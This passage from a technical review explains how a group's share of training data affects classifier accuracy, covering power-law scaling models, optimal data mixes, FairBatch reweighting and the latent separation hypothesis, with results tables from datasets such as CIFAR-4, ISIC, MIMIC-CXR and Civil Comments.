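If that is right, matching the label counts did not match the cases behind them. A woman's scan labeled "Alzheimer's" would show a different stage of disease than a man's scan with the same label, much as classifying a pneumothorax with a drain is a different task from classifying one without. Replacing men with women would then change both the group mix and the mix of cases. To change only the group mix, an experimenter also has to match severity or treatment within each label.

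## How does a group's error depend on its share, and which mix is best?

When Larrazabal and colleagues replaced half the images in an all-female set of chest X-rays with images of men, AUC for women barely changed, but it fell when only a quarter of the images were of women. This pattern matches a power law, in which error shrinks as a fixed power of the number of examples, so each added example reduces error less than the one before. Rolf and colleagues describe each group's error with two power laws, one for the group's own examples and one for all examples, and derive the mix of groups that gives the lowest average error.

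### The scaling model

For a group g, the model is:

error of g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g

- n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the total number.
- σ_g² sets the size of the group-specific term, the part of the error that only the group's own examples reduce.
- τ_g² sets the size of the shared term, which shrinks with every added example, whichever group it comes from.
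- p and q set how fast the two terms shrink. Doubling n_g halves the group-specific term if p is 1 and cuts it by 29% if p is 0.5.
- δ_g is the floor, the error that remains however much data there is.

If a developer trains a separate model for each group, examples from other groups cannot help, so τ_g is zero. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model reflects this, σ_g is zero and only the total number of examples matters. Most cases lie in between. Rolf and colleagues work through a linear regression in which two groups share slopes but have different intercepts. Examples from both groups help to estimate the slopes, but only A's examples help to estimate A's intercept, and estimating that intercept adds an error proportional to 1/n_A.

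When the total amount of data is fixed, only the group-specific term of a group's error depends on the mix. If p is 0.5, that term is 1.4 times as large when the group supplies half the data as when it supplies all of it. It is 2 times as large at a quarter, 3.2 times at a tenth and 10 times at a hundredth, so most of the increase occurs at very small shares.

The model has no term for label frequency, so if base rates differ between groups, the fitted curves also include the effects of changing label frequencies.

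### The mix with the lowest average error

Let γ_g be group g's share of the population and α_g its share of the training data. The population's average error is the sum of the groups' errors, each weighted by γ_g. With n fixed, the shared terms and the floors do not depend on the mix, so minimising the average error means minimising the sum of γ_g · σ_g² · α_g^(−p), where the α_g add up to one.

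At the minimum, moving a little data from one group to another brings no gain, so the marginal benefit of more data, p · γ_g · σ_g² · α_g^(−(p+1)), must be the same for every group. Solving for α_g gives:

best α_g = (γ_g · σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / sum of the same expression over all groups

Suppose group A is 10% of the population and both groups have the same σ². If p is 1, the exponent is one half, and A's best share of the fine-tuning data is √0.1 / (√0.1 + √0.9), or 25%. If p is 0.5, A's best share is about 19%. If p is 1 but A's σ² is four times B's, A's best share rises to 40%.

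With equal constants, the best share for the smaller of two groups always lies between its population share and one half. It rises from near the population share toward one half as p increases. Collecting data in proportion to the population therefore gives the minority too little data, even when the only goal is a low average error.

The table shows how much the choice matters when p is 1 and the constants are equal. It lists the group-specific terms in units of σ²/n.

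| A's share of the data | Term for A | Term for B | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 5 | 4.6 |

The average is the same whether A's share is 10% or 50%, so a developer who looks only at the average would miss that A's term is five times as large at 10%. The average also changes little near its minimum, staying within 2% of it for any share between 20% and 30%.

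To minimise the worse group's error instead, the developer should equalise the two groups' errors. If both groups have the same constants, this requires an even split, whatever their shares of the population. If group A's σ² is four times group B's, p is 1 and the other terms are equal, group A should supply 80% of the data.

### Experiments on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues varied the mix of two groups in five datasets, keeping the training set size fixed within each dataset. They tested 25 mixes, from all of one group to all of the other, and ran each with ten random seeds.

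| Dataset | Task | Groups | Base rates | Training size | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | Moves by air or by land | Animals / vehicles | 50% / 50% | 10,000 | Fine-tuned ResNet-18 |
| ISIC | Malignant skin lesion | Aged 55 or over / under 55 | 31.4% / 8.4% | 4,092 | Fine-tuned ResNet-18 |
| Goodreads | Rating of 1–5 from a book review | History / fantasy | Mean rating 4.10 / 4.15 | 50,000 | Logistic regression |
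| Mooc | Earns an online course certificate | At most secondary education / more | 5.2% / 8.2% | 3,897 | Random forest |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Women / men | 10.9% / 30.6% | 10,771 | Random forest |

Only CIFAR-4 held label frequencies fixed by design. In Adult, changing the data from all men to all women cuts the frequency of high incomes by almost two thirds. Only the two image datasets involve fine-tuning. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, is not pre-trained.

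Rolf and colleagues built CIFAR-4 from four classes in a standard dataset of small photographs. The labels are air (birds and planes) and land (horses and cars), and the groups are animals and vehicles. Each group has one class per label, so replacing animals with vehicles changes the group mix but keeps the base rate in each group at 50%. At one extreme, a network fine-tuned only on planes and cars has to tell birds from horses.

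Average error stayed nearly flat over the middle range of mixes but rose steeply when animals supplied less than 10% or more than 80% of the images. Animals counted for only 10% of the average, a weight the researchers chose because no natural population of such photographs exists. At that weight, a shortage of animals has to raise animal error by ten percentage points to raise the average by one, if vehicle error is unchanged. Each group's error still varied considerably within the flat range, so a developer could choose a mix that suits one group better with little increase in average error.

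CIFAR-4 is therefore clean evidence that a group's share can affect its accuracy when label frequencies are held fixed. But women's X-rays look much more like men's than birds and horses look like planes and cars, so the size of the effect may not carry over to demographic groups.

On ISIC, an archive of skin-lesion images, the average loss (one minus AUC) rose when fewer than 20% of the images came from older patients. This may have happened because the network had too few malignant examples, rather than too few older patients. A training set of 4,092 images contains about 1,280 malignant lesions if all the patients are older, but only about 340 if all are younger.

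In the other three datasets, average loss depended less on the mix, though the best mixes still contained some data from each group. The effect of a small share also depended on whether the model's inputs included information about group membership. When Rolf and colleagues added sex and related features to Adult, or demographic features to Mooc, groups with very small shares tended to lose more accuracy. This is expected from the regression with separate intercepts, because a model that can treat a group separately has to learn more from that group's few examples.

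### What the fitted curves look like

Varying the mix at a single total size cannot separate the group-specific term from the shared term, so Rolf and colleagues trained more models on 99 combinations of group sizes with different totals. They fitted the curve to 1,240 results per dataset and let p and q differ between groups.

| Dataset and group | σ | p | τ | q | Floor δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
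| CIFAR-4, animals | 1.9 | 0.47 | ≈ 0 | – | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-4, vehicles | 1.6 | 0.54 | ≈ 0 | – | 0.001 |
| ISIC, 55 or over | 0.61 | 0.20 | ≈ 0 | – | ≈ 0 |
| ISIC, under 55 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.30 | ≈ 0 |
| Goodreads, history | 0.16 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Goodreads, fantasy | 0.62 | 0.02 | 3.1 | 0.39 | ≈ 0 |
| Mooc, at most secondary | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.63 | ≈ 0 |
| Mooc, more than secondary | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.61 | ≈ 0 |
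| Adult, women | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.59 | ≈ 0 |
| Adult, men | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

For CIFAR-4, the shared term is nearly zero, so vehicle images barely improved accuracy on animals, and vice versa. Doubling the number of animal images cuts the group-specific term for animals by 28%. With 10,000 images, the average error predicted from the fitted curves is lowest when a little over a quarter of the images are of animals, and an even split raises it by less than a tenth.

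On ISIC, the shared term is near zero for older patients but not for younger ones, which suggests that training on images of older patients improves accuracy on younger ones but not the reverse. The labels may again be the reason, since most of the malignant examples come from older patients. In the three datasets without images, total dataset size generally affected a group's error more than the number of examples from that group did.

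### Choosing a mix from a pilot sample

A developer could in principle fit these curves to a small sample and use them to plan a larger collection. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with Goodreads reviews. They drew 2,500 from each genre, fitted the curves and computed the mix with the lowest predicted loss for whichever genre had the higher loss. They drew new training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews with that mix and compared the results with those from an even split and from the population mix, which is 38% history.

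Over ten trials, the computed mix gave the lowest average loss for the worse genre at every size, and average loss over the population was no higher. But the results varied a lot between trials, and the recommended share of history reviews varied even more.

| New training set | Range of recommended history shares | Best share in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.02% to 4% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% to 5% | 6% |
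| 20,000 | 0.005% to 14% | 3% |
| 40,000 | 0.002% to 82% | 7% |

For a set of 40,000 reviews, one pilot sample led to an allocation of less than one history review, and another led to more than 32,000. Rolf and colleagues advise treating estimates from pilot samples as one signal among many, especially when the new dataset is much larger than the pilot.

The recommendations also call for caution because the researchers fitted the curves only to samples with at least 250 reviews from a genre. At 5,000 total reviews, the highest recommended share was 4%, or 200 history reviews, so every recommendation relied on extending a curve below the range of the data used to fit it.

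The best mix also depends on the goal. In the main Goodreads experiment, the share of history that gave the lowest average loss was close to its population share of 38%, but the share that gave the lowest loss on whichever genre had the higher loss was never above 7%.

### Where the model fits badly

The fitted curves follow the overall trends in the data, but many of the individual parameters are too uncertain to tell us much. For fantasy reviews, the estimate of σ is 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.69. Removing demographic features from Mooc changed σ for the less educated group from 0.08 to 0.41 and p from 0.14 to 1.0. Rolf and colleagues warn that a range of parameters can fit the same data, which is a common problem with power laws, and suggest comparing power laws with other types of curve.

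The formula for the best mix also assumes that p is the same for every group, but the fitted values often differ between groups. The curves leave out very small groups. For CIFAR-4, the fit begins at 500 images per group, or 5% of the main training set, so the curves provide little information about the range where a group's error rises fastest. The model also gives an infinite error for a group with no examples, though a real classifier often does reasonably well on such a group.

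Alloula and colleagues repeated the fitting procedure on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and got unstable results for sex. The estimate of σ was 0 for women and 278 for men, with a standard deviation of 647. They attribute this to the lack of a clear trend to fit, because accuracy for each sex hardly changed with its share. In the earlier study, accuracy had improved for every group as its share grew.

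The strange value for men has little effect on the predicted loss. The fitted p was 2, so with 10,000 images of men the group-specific term adds less than 0.001. When this term is so small, very different combinations of σ and p give nearly the same predictions, so the data do not determine which combination is right. The fit is compatible with the limiting case in which groups are irrelevant, but it is useless for calculating a best mix.

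Alloula and colleagues instead fitted straight lines, which give a stable measure of how much a group responds to the mix but miss the curvature. When they measured slopes only in the outermost tenths of the range, where one group is nearly absent, the slopes were on average about twice as steep as those over the whole range. They advise against recommending precise ratios, such as 35% women and 65% men, because confounders, noise and differences in how informative the examples are would make them unreliable. Label frequencies also changed with the mix for most of their groups, including the sexes, so the fitted slopes do not isolate the effect of share.

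Adding data from one group can worsen a model's performance on others. Rolf and colleagues found an example in the ISIC archive, which combines images from several studies. The largest study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of SONIC's images were benign. Leaving them out raised AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, although the training set shrank by 44%.

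Coloured patches make many SONIC images easy to recognise, so a network can learn to classify them as benign without learning much about lesions. Removing the SONIC images also raised the share of malignant images from roughly 10% to 18%. The result is good evidence that the source of extra data matters, but not that the group mix matters on its own.

### When one group is harder to classify

Even if the model held exactly, equal shares would give the lowest worst-group error only when the groups have equal constants. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when one group is harder to classify. They used artificial data in which two groups, called men and women, were initially equally easy to classify and both labels were equally common. They flipped the labels of 0% to 50% of the women's training examples and varied the groups' shares in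 steps of 10%.

An even split was best when no labels were flipped. As more of the women's labels were flipped, the best mix contained a larger share of women, and the mix with the smallest gap between the sexes also had the highest overall accuracy. Compared with an even split, training on 80% women left a gap 1.3 points wider when 25% of the women's labels were flipped, but 10.6 points narrower when 40% were.

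This fits the scaling model if the noise raises σ² rather than the floor. The noise was apparently only in the training data, because the networks still classified about 75% of women correctly with 40% of labels flipped. That would be impossible if 40% of the test labels were also wrong. Each noisy training example is then less informative, but a model can still learn the boundary between the labels from enough of them. If women's test cases were ambiguous instead, extra data would not remove the resulting error, and a developer could close the gap only by making the model worse for men.

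*Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) theoretically analyses a classifier with a single feature and noisy labels, and shows that the conflict between a representative sample and a fair classifier grows as one group becomes harder to learn than the other.

Claucich and colleagues also fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks on two real datasets. They started with equal numbers of images for all four combinations of sex and label, then varied the share of men. The labels stay balanced as long as each sex still has equal numbers of both labels.

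On CelebA, the networks classified hair colour less accurately for men when the fine-tuning data was balanced. The best mix was 80% men, which narrowed the gap by 3.4 points and raised overall accuracy by 0.45%. On CheXpert, where the task was to detect lung opacity, women were only slightly harder to classify with balanced data, and the best mix was 60% women.

The CelebA result is the more persuasive of the two because the gap shrank and overall accuracy rose. But the accuracy gain is small, and picking the best of several mixes after seeing the results tends to exaggerate the benefit. Claucich and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured difficulty only by the gap at equal shares. A network may do better on one sex for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, for example because images of that sex vary less.

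Averaging the predictions of several networks also helped the weaker group. With the CelebA mix fixed at 80% men, it raised accuracy by a further 1.5 points for men and 0.7 points for women.

### Many mixes can be nearly as good

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* whether the balanced mix is the only good one. In their mathematical model, each example has one feature that depends on its label and another that depends on its group. They calculated the best linear classifier for each of 117,649 training mixes, then its accuracy on a test set with equal cells. A balanced training set gave 92.1% accuracy, and a tenth of the mixes gave at least 91.8%.

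These mixes differ in label frequency as well as group shares. In the model, if the labels are balanced and only the group mix changes, the group feature carries no information about the label. The best classifier therefore gives it no weight, and accuracy is the same at every mix.

That follows partly because Pan and colleagues calculate the classifier from the full distribution, not a limited sample. Their model captures the harm from correlations and uneven labels but leaves out the harm from having too few examples, which the group-specific term in the scaling model describes. The two models are best seen as covering different parts of the problem.

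### Adjusting the mix during training

A developer can adjust the mix during training instead of fixing it in advance. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) does this through a form of reweighting that changes how often each group appears in the minibatches, the small sets of examples that a network processes at each training step.

One version of the algorithm is designed to equalize sensitivity in groups A and B. It draws a positive from A with probability λ, a positive from B with probability f − λ and a negative with probability 1 − f, where f is the frequency of positives. After each pass through the data, it raises λ by a small step if the error on positives is higher in A and lowers λ if it is higher in B. The label frequency stays at f throughout.

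Another version targets equalised odds, meaning equal sensitivity and specificity across groups, by adjusting A's share of the positives and its share of the negatives separately. Label frequencies stay fixed, but the two shares can become unequal, which correlates group with label. A third version targets equal rates of positive predictions and also lets label frequencies change.

Roh and colleagues compared FairBatch with cutting the larger group down to the size of the smaller one. On the Adult dataset, with logistic regression, cutting the larger group left the disparity in sensitivity at 0.054, the same as with ordinary training. FairBatch reduced it to 0.011, while accuracy fell from 84.5% to 84.4%. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) likewise reports that balanced sampling does not necessarily make a classifier fairer than ordinary sampling does.

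The fine-tuning experiments used UTKFace, a collection of 23,708 face photographs, with race as the group. A pre-trained ResNet-18 classified gender with 89.3% accuracy before the intervention, 89.4% with FairBatch and 59.2% after cutting. When it classified age, the disparity in equalised odds fell from 0.311 to 0.220 with FairBatch and to 0.139 after cutting, but accuracy after cutting was only 46.6%, and a small disparity is easier to reach when a classifier does badly on every group.

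These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the mix, because removing examples also shrinks the dataset and can change label frequencies. Adaptive sampling may not find the best mix either. Roh and colleagues prove that adjusting a single share step by step reaches the smallest gap under conditions that simple models such as logistic regression usually meet, but they have no such guarantee for neural networks. Adaptive sampling, like other forms of reweighting, adds no new examples of a small group. Rolf and colleagues prove that changing the group shares can often allow the same weighted loss to be estimated with less noise.

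## Why do some groups respond to their share of the data while others do not?

The scaling model gives each group its own constants, so it can describe a group that hardly responds to its share as easily as one that responds strongly. But it does not explain the difference, and a developer has to train many models on different mixes to estimate the constants. Alloula and colleagues propose an explanation and a cheaper test. In their view, a group's share matters when the pre-trained model already represents that group differently from other examples with the same label. They first posted the work in December 2025 as *Representation Invariance and Allocation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) and later retitled it *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*

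### How much the response varies

The experiments covered four tasks with two labels each. A small network classified handwritten MNIST digits, coloured red or green, as even or odd. A DenseNet-121 detected pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR, and a vision transformer classified skin lesions from HAM10000 as malignant or benign. BERT, a language model, detected toxic online comments in the Civil Comments dataset.

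For each task, the researchers first trained a base model on a random sample of the data. They then fine-tuned it on eleven training sets in which one group's share of the examples ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Each set contained 22,353 X-rays, 3,184 skin images, 24,000 comments or 24,000 digits, depending on the task. They ran each allocation nine times, using three base models and three random draws per model.

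The researchers fitted a straight line to each group's balanced accuracy against its share of the data, then averaged the two slopes. A slope of 0.10 means that, on the fitted line, a group's balanced accuracy is ten percentage points higher when the group supplies all the fine-tuning data than when it supplies none. The table gives some of the slopes.

| Dataset and attribute | Base rates of the two groups | Slope, all weights fine-tuned | Slope, last layer only |
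|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, source of the image | 23% / 13% | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Civil Comments, mentions sexual orientation | 11% / 26% | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| HAM10000, location of the lesion | 16% / 17% | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| HAM10000, sex | 11% / 22% | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Civil Comments, mentions race | 10% / 26% | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| MIMIC-CXR, frontal or lateral view | 16% / 26% | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| MIMIC-CXR, portable or fixed scanner | 35% / 11% | 0.026 | 0.014 |
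| MIMIC-CXR, under or over 60 | 16% / 28% | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 20% / 25% | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| MIMIC-CXR, English-speaking or not | 22% / 22% | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| MIMIC-CXR, white or non-white | 17% / 25% | −0.003 | −0.002 |

Under full fine-tuning, a group's share of the data strongly affected its accuracy when groups were defined by the source of a skin image, but had almost no effect when they were defined by the sex or race of X-ray patients. Random splits of each dataset, where the true slope should be zero, gave slopes of 0.000 for MIMIC-CXR, 0.008 for Civil Comments and −0.010 for HAM10000, so a difference of about one point means little in the last two datasets.

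Retraining only the last layer, with the rest of the network frozen, produced no slope above 0.020. Small slopes are expected here because the last layer can only reweight features that the network already computes. Training from scratch produced loss slopes about ten times as steep as those from last-layer fine-tuning. Smaller fine-tuning sets of X-rays also gave slightly steeper slopes.

Even when a group's allocation was 0%, the model had already trained on that group, because the base model learned the same task from a random sample containing both groups. For MIMIC-CXR, that sample had 33,237 images, more than the fine-tuning set. By contrast, the chest X-ray experiment that found lower AUC for a sex supplying a quarter of the images started from a network trained on ordinary photographs. Prior training on X-rays of both sexes may be one reason Alloula and colleagues found so little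 effect. Differences in prior training also make comparisons between their datasets risky, because the base model for HAM10000 trained on only 2,000 images.

### Three common explanations

Alloula and colleagues checked whether three properties of a group predicted how much its loss fell as its share rose: rarity in the base model's training data, poor accuracy before fine-tuning, and class imbalance within the group, meaning one label is much more common than the other.

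Rarity alone does not explain which groups respond, even though a model has the most to learn about groups it has rarely encountered. Patients with support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, supply only about a fifth of the MIMIC-CXR data, yet loss on their X-rays did not fall as their share grew. Some of the groups that the base model classified worst also barely improved. Their images may be ambiguous, in which case adding more of them would not make the task easier. Groups with strong class imbalance did not reliably benefit either.

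The coloured digits are a clear counterexample to all three explanations. The researchers split them by colour and, separately, by whether the digit was low or high. The groups in both splits were equally common, had equal starting accuracy and contained equal numbers of even and odd digits. The explanations therefore predict that accuracy should respond equally to both splits, but it depended strongly on the mix of low and high digits and hardly at all on the mix of colours.

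The evidence against these explanations is less decisive in the real datasets. Alloula and colleagues conclude that none of them correlates consistently with sensitivity. But in Civil Comments, the comments that mention sexual orientation or race have the steepest slopes, and they are also the rarest (3% and 9%) and the most often toxic (26% each). Either rarity or label frequency could therefore explain the pattern in that dataset.

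The effect of label frequency can be examined more directly. As a group's share goes from 0% to 100%, the label frequency changes by the difference between the two groups' base rates. Alloula and colleagues report the base rates and slopes needed to calculate how closely this difference correlates with sensitivity, measured by the size of the loss slope.

| Dataset | Number of splits | Correlation, last layer only | Correlation, all weights fine-tuned |
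|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 6 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 11 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| HAM10000 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.34 |

These correlations rest on few data points, but they suggest that changes in label frequencies explain part of the apparent sensitivity, especially in last-layer fine-tuning. Loss is a poor measure for ruling this out, because it can fall when a model's average score moves closer to the correct value, even if the model is no better at distinguishing positives from negatives.

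The last-layer results for sexual orientation look like an upward shift in scores. The loss slope was −0.026, the steepest in Civil Comments, but the slopes for balanced accuracy and AUC were 0.000 and 0.002. A model fine-tuned only on comments that mention sexual orientation learns that toxicity is common and gives higher scores, which lowers its loss on those comments without improving their ranking. Age in HAM10000 had the largest improvement in loss of any last-layer split, but its balanced accuracy fell slightly.

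Full fine-tuning gives stronger evidence of a response to group share. The AUC slope for sexual orientation was 0.089, so the model ranked these comments better after training on more of them. The improvement is not purely an effect of the group mix, though, because a larger share of the group also adds more toxic examples.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, found that base rates played a similar role in intensive-care records. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group. They repeated this across 12 hospitals with three types of model. Label frequency and dataset size both varied, and the models were not fine-tuned from larger ones.

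Raising a group's share had no significant relationship with its accuracy. The change in mean discrepancy was a better predictor. Tan and colleagues use this term for the gap between the fraction of a group that the model labels positive and the fraction that is actually positive. When adding a hospital's data narrowed this gap, accuracy for minority groups tended to rise.

Part of that relationship is arithmetic. If a model labels 30% of a group positive and only 20% are positive, its accuracy on that group cannot exceed 90%. The result still shows why class imbalance within a group is too narrow a test, since extra data can help or hurt depending on whether it moves the model's rate of positive predictions toward or away from the group's base rate.

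### The latent separation hypothesis

For each input, a neural network's second-to-last layer outputs a list of numbers called an embedding. In the DenseNet used for X-rays, the list has 1,024 numbers, so each image is a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, often called the latent space. The last layer divides this space with a boundary between positives and negatives.

If frontal and lateral X-rays with effusion occupy one region of this space and those without effusion occupy another, a boundary learned from frontal views will also work for lateral views. Replacing one view with the other in the fine-tuning data will then change accuracy little. If the two views occupy different regions, a boundary learned from one may misclassify images from the other, so the model needs examples of both.

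The latent separation hypothesis is that the more a pre-trained model separates two groups in its latent space, the more each group's accuracy depends on its share of the fine-tuning data. The idea comes from domain adaptation, the study of how models trained on one source of data perform on another. Theory in that field links errors on the new source to the distance between the two sources' representations.

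The groups' distributions have to be compared within each label, positives with positives and negatives with negatives. If frontal views are more often positive than lateral ones, the two groups will have different distributions overall even when their distributions within each label are the same.

Alloula and colleagues measure separation by total variation distance, the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For distributions over a set of bins, the formula is:

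TV(P, Q) = ½ · sum over bins of |P(bin) − Q(bin)|

Suppose the latent space has three regions, which contain 50%, 30% and 20% of group A's positives and 40%, 30% and 30% of group B's. The absolute differences are 10, 0 and 10 points, so the total variation distance, which is half their sum, is 0.1. A classifier's sensitivity for A and for B can therefore differ by at most ten points, whichever regions it labels positive.

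### A limit on how far accuracy can change

Alloula and colleagues use this property to prove a limit on sensitivity to the mix. Let ε be the total variation distance between the two groups' embeddings, measured within each label on the test data, or an upper limit on it if it differs between labels. Take two classifiers that use the same embeddings but come from fine-tuning on different mixes. Then, for balanced accuracy:

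change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

The proof takes four steps.

1. Look only at the positive test examples. A classifier labels everything in some part of the latent space positive, so its sensitivity for a group is the fraction of that group's positives in that part. By the definition of total variation distance, the two groups' sensitivities differ by at most ε.
2. Overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the two, so it lies between them. Each group's sensitivity is therefore within ε of overall sensitivity.
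3. The same argument applies to the negatives and to specificity. Since balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, a group's balanced accuracy is within ε of overall balanced accuracy.
4. This holds for both classifiers. Group A's accuracy under the first mix is within ε of overall accuracy under the first mix, and its accuracy under the second mix is within ε of overall accuracy under the second. A's accuracy can therefore change by at most ε, plus the change in overall accuracy, plus another ε.

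If ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy does not change, changing the mix can move either group's accuracy by at most ten points. Another version of the paper gives a bound of 4ε instead of 2ε, because its proof adds the differences for the two labels rather than averaging them.

The limit is tighter for large groups. In step 2, a group's sensitivity differs from the overall figure by at most ε times the *other* group's share of the positive test examples. If 90% of the test examples in each label come from A, A's accuracy stays within 0.1ε of the overall figure, while B's can be up to 0.9ε away. The general result uses the looser bound ε for both groups.

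The four steps don't refer to the training data, so the inequality limits how much any two classifiers can differ in their treatment of one group relative to everyone else. This holds whether their training data differed in group mix, label frequency or anything else. Changes that affect both groups equally appear in the second term, so low separation guarantees low sensitivity only if overall accuracy is stable. It was stable in the experiments, where its standard deviation across mixes was 0.016 in MNIST and at most 0.002 in the three real datasets.

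Alloula and colleagues assume that the label frequency and each group's base rate stay the same when the group mix changes. This is possible only if the two groups have equal base rates. The assumption helps attribute a change in accuracy to the group mix, but the inequality for balanced accuracy does not depend on it.

Fine-tuning all the weights changes the embeddings, so a single value of ε no longer covers both models. The same steps work with a separate value for each model, and the limit becomes the sum of the two values plus the change in overall accuracy. In the examples the researchers checked, separation under full fine-tuning stayed roughly constant across mixes and close to its base-model value.

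The theorem rules out a large relative change when the separation is small, but it does not imply one when the separation is large. In the mathematical model of Pan and colleagues, for example, when labels are balanced and only the group mix changes, the best classifier ignores the group feature however far apart the groups are on it. Separation matters only if the groups also need different decision boundaries, which total variation distance does not measure.

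### How well the separation can be measured

Estimating a distance between two distributions in 1,024 dimensions would require a very large number of examples, so Alloula and colleagues simplified the embeddings with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. They kept enough directions to cover at least 70% of the variance, which took between 2 and 81 depending on the dataset. For each label and direction, they sorted the two groups' test examples into 50 bins and calculated the total variation distance between the groups. They then averaged these distances over the directions.

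This average can be far below the separation in the theorem. If two groups do not overlap along one direction but coincide along 49 others, the average is 0.02 but the separation is 1. A last layer could use that one direction to treat the groups completely differently, so doubling the average does not give a guaranteed limit on how much accuracy can change.

Small samples, by contrast, raise the estimate, because even two random halves of the same data will not fill 50 bins identically. HAM10000's test set has only 175 malignant lesions. If random halves of these were spread over 50 equally likely bins, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.4. In the experiments, even random groups in HAM10000 had estimates above 0.25. Alloula and colleagues regard the estimates for this dataset as unreliable, and the 4ε version of the limit exceeds 1 there, so it rules nothing out.

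For most groups in the other datasets, that version of the limit was between 0 and 0.4. This excludes some outcomes but is much wider than the observed changes in last-layer accuracy, which never exceeded about two points over the whole range of mixes. The practical value of the separation estimate therefore depends more on whether it ranks groups correctly than on the limit.

The researchers' results with two other measures are somewhat reassuring. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and the Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of the embeddings. The Fréchet distance accounts for correlations between directions, so it does not have the same weakness as an average over single directions. All three measures were strongly correlated across groups, and the estimates changed little when the researchers used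 the full embeddings or a different number of components.

### Tests of the hypothesis

Only the MNIST experiment matched label frequencies by design. A network that distinguishes even from odd digits must recognise shapes but does not need colour, so low and high digits should lie further apart in its latent space than red and green ones. The estimated distance was 0.17 between low and high digits and about half that between red and green ones, close to the value for random groups.

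As predicted, accuracy on low and high digits dropped sharply as each group's share fell, while accuracy on red and green digits hardly depended on the mix. A network fine-tuned on one colour also worked on the other, but a network fine-tuned on high digits did not learn to classify low ones.

This is good evidence that separation can distinguish a group mix that affects accuracy from one that does not, but it is an easy case. Low and high digits are different objects, much like the animals and vehicles in the CIFAR-4 experiment, so there is little reason to expect a network to learn about a 2 from pictures of an 8.

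Across the groups in each of the three real datasets, separation in the base model correlated significantly with the loss slope. This was true for all three distance measures, and the correlation persisted under full fine-tuning and training from scratch. Image attributes, such as the X-ray view or the source of a skin photograph, generally produced more separation and more sensitivity than demographic attributes.

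Attributes with high separation also tend to have unequal base rates. For example, images from portable scanners look different from those from fixed scanners and are far more often positive. Each comparison includes between 5 and 11 splits, too few for the correlations to distinguish the influence of separation from that of label frequency.

AUC provides somewhat better evidence, because a uniform shift in scores does not affect it. The difference between a group's AUC after fine-tuning on that group alone and its AUC after fine-tuning without it grew with separation. Under full fine-tuning, the AUC slope was 0.077 for the source of skin images and 0.012 for X-ray view, compared with 0.002 for the sex of X-ray patients and 0.001 for race. Label frequency is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though the number of positive examples still changed with the mix.

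Alloula and colleagues note that many attributes have nearly equal base rates across groups, but their list includes some with clear differences. The rates differ by five and eight points for sex and race in MIMIC-CXR, and for race in Civil Comments they are 10% and 26% in the paper's own table. Apart from random splits, only three attributes in the real datasets have base rates that differ by no more than one point between groups, and these are the closest thing to a controlled test outside MNIST.

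| Attribute | Base rates | Separation | Slope, all weights fine-tuned | Slope for a random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, English-speaking or not | 22% / 22% | Not stated in the text | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Civil Comments, before or after 2017 | 11% / 11% | Similar to a random split | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| HAM10000, trunk or extremities | 16% / 17% | Similar to a random split | 0.082 | −0.010 |

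The comment dates fit the hypothesis, with low separation and a slope close to that of a random split. The lesion locations do not fit it, because their separation was comparable to that of random groups, but balanced accuracy changed by about eight points over the full range of mixes, and the AUC slope was 0.049. The estimates for HAM10000 are so noisy that they may have missed a real separation between lesions on the trunk and on the extremities. Either way, a developer who relied on the estimate would have wrongly concluded that the mix of locations was unimportant.

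Correlations also cannot establish that separation causes sensitivity, so the researchers tried to reduce the separation. While training the base model on MIMIC-CXR, they added a penalty for the distance between the average embeddings of frontal and lateral views with the same label. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixes of views, as before.

The slope for balanced accuracy fell from 0.016 to −0.007, and the accuracy gap between the views narrowed. But overall accuracy fell by more than ten points.

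The experiment is suggestive at best. The penalty may have removed features that help detect effusion, and a model with poorer features could respond less to any change in its data. The effect it removed was also small to begin with. In the main last-layer experiments, the slope for view was only 0.001. A more convincing test would lower separation without lowering accuracy, but this may be impossible for X-ray views. Fluid looks different from the front and from the side, so a good classifier probably needs to represent the two views differently.

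### Predicting which groups to balance

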